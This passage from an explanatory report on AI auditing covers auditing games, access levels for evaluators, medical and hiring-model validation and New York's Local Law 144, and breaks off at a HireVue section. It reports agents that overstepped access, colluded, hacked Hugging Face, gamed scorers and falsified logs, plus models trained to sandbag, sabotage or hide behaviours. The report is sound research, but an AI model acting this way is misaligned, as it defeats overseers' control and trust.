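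Sheshadri and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in an open-weight model, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. With the best black-box tools, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, it succeeded 52% to 58% of the time.

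White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points on average. The investigator often followed false leads or failed to turn a good clue into the right hypothesis. For a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A white-box tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the activations raised this to 8 runs, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

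These results weaken the idea that deeper access automatically makes a better audit. They don't show that deeper access is useless, because a white-box auditor can also use every black-box method, and the investigator was a relatively small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the best black-box tools also need more access than customers normally get, because the auditor has to write part of the model's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Companies would have to enable these functions for auditors even if they kept the model's internals private.

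Auditors do especially badly when a model hides its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes (simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations). It classified only one of the five models correctly, and the one model it declared fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Relying on the probes would have given somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough.

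In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging before a test, even if auditors can't yet detect it reliably.

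A model that makes no effort to hide is much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the sabotage in almost every relevant conversation, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. The auditor relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so this was largely a black-box success. But the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work, and an outsider unfamiliar with that work would probably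 have written less revealing tests.

Success rates in these games don't transfer directly to real audits. Researchers plant faults through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. But they may also hide a fault more thoroughly than ordinary training would. Players know what sort of fault they are looking for, and afterwards they learn whether they were right. A real auditor doesn't know how many faults there are, so finding one doesn't mean the search is complete.

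### Levels of access

Knowing whether an auditor had black-box or white-box access is not enough to judge an audit. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time available. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and read each as corresponding to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what that means.

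| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | Standing instructions, topics covered in training, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds training on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities of output words | Adds tool settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
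| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | Adds detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, and AL3 when, for example, a release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach today. Outside evaluators often get much less time than even AL1 requires, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The statements about internal tests at AL1 can also be very brief. OpenAI, for example, assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and private arrangements may have gone further.

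Having one kind of access does little to make up for lacking another. Evaluators who get a model's weights for only a week may achieve little, because they need time to adapt their tools. If they get twenty days with an early version, they may end up with results for a model the company has since changed.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about leaks. Even grey-box access can expose trade secrets, since an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to help plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Access to training data or user records raises privacy problems, and Cen and Alur note that European data protection law allows auditors to handle personal data only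 where necessary and proportionate. Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. These problems are real, but Casper and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

Controlled query systems can prevent many leaks. The auditor submits a program, which runs on the company's servers and returns the results, so the weights never leave those servers. OpenAI already let customers retrain GPT-3.5 this way. Alternatively, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones. Deciding which results to return is difficult because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model. Cryptographic methods could allow checks on data without revealing it, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools still need to become more efficient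 and easier to operate at scale.

Auditors who need freer access can work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of everything the auditor opens would reduce the risk further. Audits would still take staff time, and some of these measures would add to it.

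Auditors also need some of that staff time for themselves. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like one given nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can explain in minutes which of several test reports the company acted on, or why it abandoned a safeguard. Even a technical test may depend on such help, since developers can spend weeks or months working out the right settings for retraining a large model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, to save time, companies appoint a liaison for the evaluators. That would help with logistics, but the auditor must still be free to speak to the engineers directly.

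## Can a test of a model speak for the way it is used?

Even an auditor who has examined the whole model and questioned its engineers may know little about the hospital or office where people use it. The patients or job applicants there may differ from those in the test. The developer may have trained the model to predict something that only roughly matches what its users need. Staff may ignore the output or trust it too much, and other software may affect the model's inputs and what happens afterwards. Any of this can change after the audit. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record each patient's outcome.

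### A sepsis model meets new patients

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had tested it at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

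Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, they measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so a doctor would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

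Both sets of figures can be correct. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients doctors had already identified. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

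A model's performance can also vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes results for nine hospitals in one American network, where the same model scored from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest scores came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. Some models do hold up elsewhere, but nobody can know that without running outside tests. Another Epic product, which predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own.

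In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the first version running in the background for comparison.

| Version | Tested by | Where | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
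| First | Epic | 3 sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Singh's team | 1 hospital | 0.63 |
| First | Studies in the review by Patel and colleagues | 9 hospitals in one network | 0.54–0.72 |
| First | Wong and colleagues | 4 health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 3 sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues | 4 health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers defined sepsis differently. Still, the second version clearly outperformed the first at all four health systems and roughly matched Epic's figures.

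Even so, a hospital could not safely have copied its settings from another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases than it planned for. The AUROC also excludes 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. These patients already met the definition of sepsis by the end of the first hour and had no blood count, and the model gives no reliable score that early without one.

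### Predicting the wrong thing well

Developers train models on outcomes they can measure, which may be poor substitutes for the outcomes that matter. The best-known example is software that American health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra nursing and appointments, which are too expensive to offer everyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

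The software ranked patients by predicted health costs. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have worse access to care. In this hospital's records, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). A model that predicted costs perfectly would have reproduced the 12% gap and missed most of the difference in illness.

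An audit could easily have passed this model, even an audit for racial bias. A common fairness test, calibration, asks whether patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whatever their race. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the criterion is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

If Y is cost, a perfect forecaster of cost meets the criterion because everyone with the same score costs the same. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, the model fails, at 4.8 against 3.8. The result therefore depends on the auditor's choice of Y, and an auditor who accepts the developer's target will choose cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026).

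This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because sicker patients do tend to cost more. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, reports that the team considered cost a reasonable choice on some level. The researchers could detect the problem because they had linked the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining the model on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

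### The people who act on the output

A prediction helps a patient only if someone does something different because of it. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom Epic's first model flagged at Michigan, 660 got antibiotics in time anyway. That left 183 whom a prompt response to the alert might have helped, or about one for every 38 alerts. An equally accurate model might be more useful in a hospital with slower staff, and less useful in one where staff have stopped reading the alerts because so many were false alarms.

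Staff responses to alerts can also change a model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a clinician to order both, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed about the same after they introduced the new model.

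Running the model silently, with staff unable to see its scores, would avoid this problem. Wong and colleagues couldn't do that with both versions because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. A silent trial also can't show how staff respond to the alerts, which hospitals also need to know. Their study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts reduce deaths, and even an accurate model might not reduce them.

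### The software around the model

Employers often use several hiring tools in sequence, and *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) argues that auditors must judge each tool by its place in that sequence. Suppose a recruiting tool shows a job mainly to men, so only 200 of the 1,000 applicants are women. A second tool ranks the CVs and shortlists 10% of each group, 20 women and 80 men. The ranking tool passes the four-fifths rule because the two selection rates are equal, but the shortlist is 80% male. An auditor who examines only the ranking tool won't discover that the recruiting tool caused the imbalance.

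The surrounding software matters even more for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) calls this software the harness, which includes the agent's instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for retrying failed steps. A model may finish a task with a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it with a simpler harness. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available.

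Test results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, the model is allowed to use. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A customer or criminal who uses more tokens, or builds a better harness, may have a more capable system than the one the auditor tested.

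Test scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI recommends choosing the test setup to suit the claim. To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. A comparison of two models needs the same conditions for both, and a test of safeguards needs the strongest credible attack. The report should state which tools, safeguards and budget the evaluators used and how many attempts they allowed.

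OpenAI has an interest in these rules. It asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding product. But most of the advice would make the company's safety claims harder to support, because it steers evaluators away from weak setups, which make models look less dangerous than they are. The guidance's bigger limitation is that it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test whether an agent will do harmful things that nobody asked for, a question that became urgent two months later.

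### What testing before release can miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before public release. This timing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that it is inadequate for advanced AI. A company may use a powerful model internally before anyone outside tests it. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models for deception, expects the most capable systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies.

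In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. An audit limited to public releases would not have covered that model. The agents also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so the results of testing those products' safeguards would not have applied to them.

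Warning signs had appeared during training. On 12 May an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for others, and by the end of the month agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July, and the hacking tests resumed. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

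At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

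These findings suggest that even a test of the right model could have missed the danger. The agents pooled their discoveries and did things none could have done alone, so testing one agent at a time might have shown much less. Tests also need reliable records, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale.

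METR's investigation was also partial. Nearly all its evidence came from 7–13 July. It did not cover the warning signs during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by a Redwood researcher, adds that the investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The account of the months before July therefore comes from OpenAI. If that account is right, an earlier audit might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the warning signs without understanding them.

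### Testing in use, and what it costs

One remedy is to audit a system where people use it, but small sites have few cases to test it on. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the sepsis model to check its performance locally, and 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. About 3.3% of the visits in the four-system study involved sepsis. At that rate, 1,000 visits would include only 33 cases, and an estimate that the model catches 60% of them would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Hospitals can pool their data to get a more precise estimate, but the average may not be accurate for any of them.

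Audits also need repeating when circumstances change. The UK AI Security Institute suggests new tests when a model surpasses the previous best during training or use, and after significant changes such as extra tools, further training for a specialised field or the ability to handle longer inputs. It also recommends testing after outside developments, because new agent software made by others may enable an unchanged model to do new things. Testing after every update would soon become impractical. If each audit took the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, a product that changed every month would almost always be under audit. Companies and auditors therefore have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new audit, and they may misjudge this.

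Auditing internal models requires giving outsiders access earlier, for instance through an assessment embedded in the company. Apollo Research proposes that outside specialists review training runs and publish only their conclusions, to protect company secrets. It concedes that developers know their own runs far better than an outsider could. Specialists could partly make up for knowing less by comparing runs across companies, but only if such reviews became normal practice.

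Incident reports can reveal what the tests missed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log cases of agents misbehaving and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Such investigations are expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, which the company provided free, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

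A company can only log the incidents it knows about. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

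## What happened when New York City made audits of hiring tools compulsory?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The research institute Data & Society called it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Much of the testing described so far was voluntary, so the law offers early evidence of what employers, auditors and regulators do when audits are compulsory.

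### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people, if its output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. It applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office, to remote jobs attached to one, and to employment agencies in the city. Screening at any stage counts, but software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply needs no audit, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. The law would therefore not cover the recruiting tool in the earlier example, which showed a job mainly to men.

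Whether a hiring tool needs an audit depends largely on the word "substantially". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the word to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can skip the audit. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition.

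An employer that uses a covered tool must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but under the rule employers need not offer an alternative process.

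Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. The employer is liable even if it bought the tool from a vendor, although the vendor may arrange the audit.

### The impact ratio

The core of the audit is a number called the impact ratio:

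impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. The auditor calculates 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations.

Some tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be misleading if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

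Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the City of New York's guidance from June 2023 explains that employers don't have to do anything in response to an audit's results. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the federal agency responsible for the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The final rule for Local Law 144 includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, although the example includes only 12 Asian women, too few for a reliable ratio. The employer in that example has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, but it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

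The required calculation leaves out several protected characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying helped keep the law's focus on race and sex (cited in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary reports the group's size and selection rate. This often removes the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

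The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would select each group at about the same rate in a large enough sample, so its impact ratios would be close to 1.0, but it would not help the employer find qualified people.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Suppose employers X and Y use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. X's process favours men and Y's favours women.

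| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer Y | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer selects one sex at half the rate of the other, yet the pooled audit finds perfect balance.

The city's rule allows both employers to publish the pooled result. An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for how much data must come from the employer that posts the audit. According to the city's guidance, the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of position.

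Allowing some pooling makes sense because, as the earlier arithmetic on subgroups showed, a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio. But in one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit, may still use a pooled one. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but it doesn't have to give each employer's ratios.

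A similar pattern occurs in real hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. It reports that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants, and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on that group. About 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the algorithms had advanced these candidates at the same rate as the most favoured group, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

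Earlier research had averaged across all the positions a vendor screened for, which hid the problem. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave Dunham the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The model would seem even-handed overall, but Bana said that "the position-by-position picture would show real bias." American employment law also judges adverse impact one position at a time, so a clean pooled audit gives an employer little protection. The study did not examine New York's published audits, so it doesn't show how many of them hide a disparity in this way.

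When many employers use the same vendor, the same people may also be rejected everywhere. Even an audit of every position would miss this, because the impact ratio only compares groups. If employers decided independently, an applicant could get the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1% with 10 applications. With a shared vendor, it would take 25, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

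### Few employers published audits

About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the *Cybersecurity Law Report* had found only five companies' audit results, through its own searches and tips from lawyers and auditors. In 2024, Wright and colleagues published a systematic search of employers' websites. According to Gerchick and colleagues, it found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of these were hard to find because employers had put them in different parts of their websites.

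Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, searched for longer. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Yet according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, much of which has automated features.

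The counts don't show how many large employers are breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may not be hiring in New York, or may have decided that its software doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Missing follow-up audits are also hard to interpret. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, but some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

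Groves and colleagues also asked auditors about their experience of the law. The auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They worried that the law left so much to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data or comply in a way that defeated the law's purpose.

### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues recorded 386 impact ratios and found that 96% were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because a full audit contains 23 ratios, so if 4% of ratios are low, the average audit will have about one. In the larger collection, every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

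These ratios are less reliable than they look because applicants don't always state their race or sex. In 83% of audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to report how many people the calculation left out, but not to estimate how including them might have changed the ratios.

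Gerchick and colleagues worked out how large the change could be. Let s be the number of people selected from a group, a the number who applied, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If every unknown applicant belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The city's final rule includes an invented example of an audit. In it, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170 ÷ 640 = 27%, if the tool rejected them all, to 420 ÷ 640 = 66%, if it selected them all. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

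Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in published audits that gave the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios that employers report to two decimal places.

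Some audits had more basic problems. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule permits when there isn't enough real data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which produces similar results for every group no matter how the tool behaves. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate, even though the definition seems exact.

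It was also hard to tell from the reports whose hiring they described. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits. They also found identical figures in reports from different companies. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to share some underlying analysis. Pooled data would be a lawful explanation, but the researchers couldn't confirm it, and an applicant reading one report would have no reason to suspect that its numbers also appeared in others.

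### The State Comptroller audits the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the review concluded that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had not designed or put in place an effective enforcement system.

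The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that it had not received a significant number and described an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The Comptroller's staff found a possible reason when they phoned in test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

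Better call handling would only partly fix this. Applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know that software made the decision, so the employers who ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A single company could account for more than one of the 17. DLA Piper's summary suggests that the two counts differ so much because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

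Both reviews started from lists of companies whose published audits had already been found by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. An employer that had posted nothing could not have been on the lists. The 17 problems therefore all involve employers that had at least tried to comply in public, and they can't be used to judge the rest.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Mayuga had already told the Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. These constraints help explain its difficulties, but because the department rarely looks for violations, having seen few is weak evidence of compliance.

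The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better complaint tracking, more help from the technology office, and stronger reviews of the audits themselves. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted the audits with the repeated figures.

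### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since changed its leadership and much of its approach. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, after the department had responded to the Comptroller. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

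The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

None of this yet shows that employers have been penalized for missing or inadequate bias audits. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to assume they were safe, because the department could quickly tighten its reviews.

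### Was the public data worth it?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it made the results of hiring audits public. Gerchick and colleagues turned the reports into an open dataset that lets anyone compare tools, auditors and years. Without the duty to publish, they could not have discovered the random scores or the repeated figures, and the Comptroller would have had much less to check. More than half of the audits in the dataset contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers could have kept such embarrassing results to themselves if they had commissioned the audits privately.

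That is a real achievement, but the data is better evidence about audits than about hiring. It comes from a few organisations that chose to publish, and nobody knows how they differ from employers that didn't. The city kept no central collection, so assembling the dataset took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers could check their copy of its data.

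The law also gave employers a reason not to publish audits. Publishing one exposed a company to scrutiny from researchers, journalists and the Comptroller, while a company that decided its software was outside the law attracted almost no attention. More active enforcement could change that incentive, but only if the department examines employers that have published nothing and finds out how much weight their recruiters give the software, which published impact ratios don't measure.

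## How is a narrow audit presented as broad approval?

Several of the New York audits with repeated figures covered tools made by HireVue, which had commissioned its own audit in 2020, before any law required one. The company records job interviews on video and sells software that scores the answers. For some jobs the score depended partly on how the candidate's face moved, and in 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained about the software to the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021 HireVue announced that an outside auditor had found that its assessments "work as advertised". The announcement and the auditor's report are now both public, so they can be compared.

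### What the auditor examined

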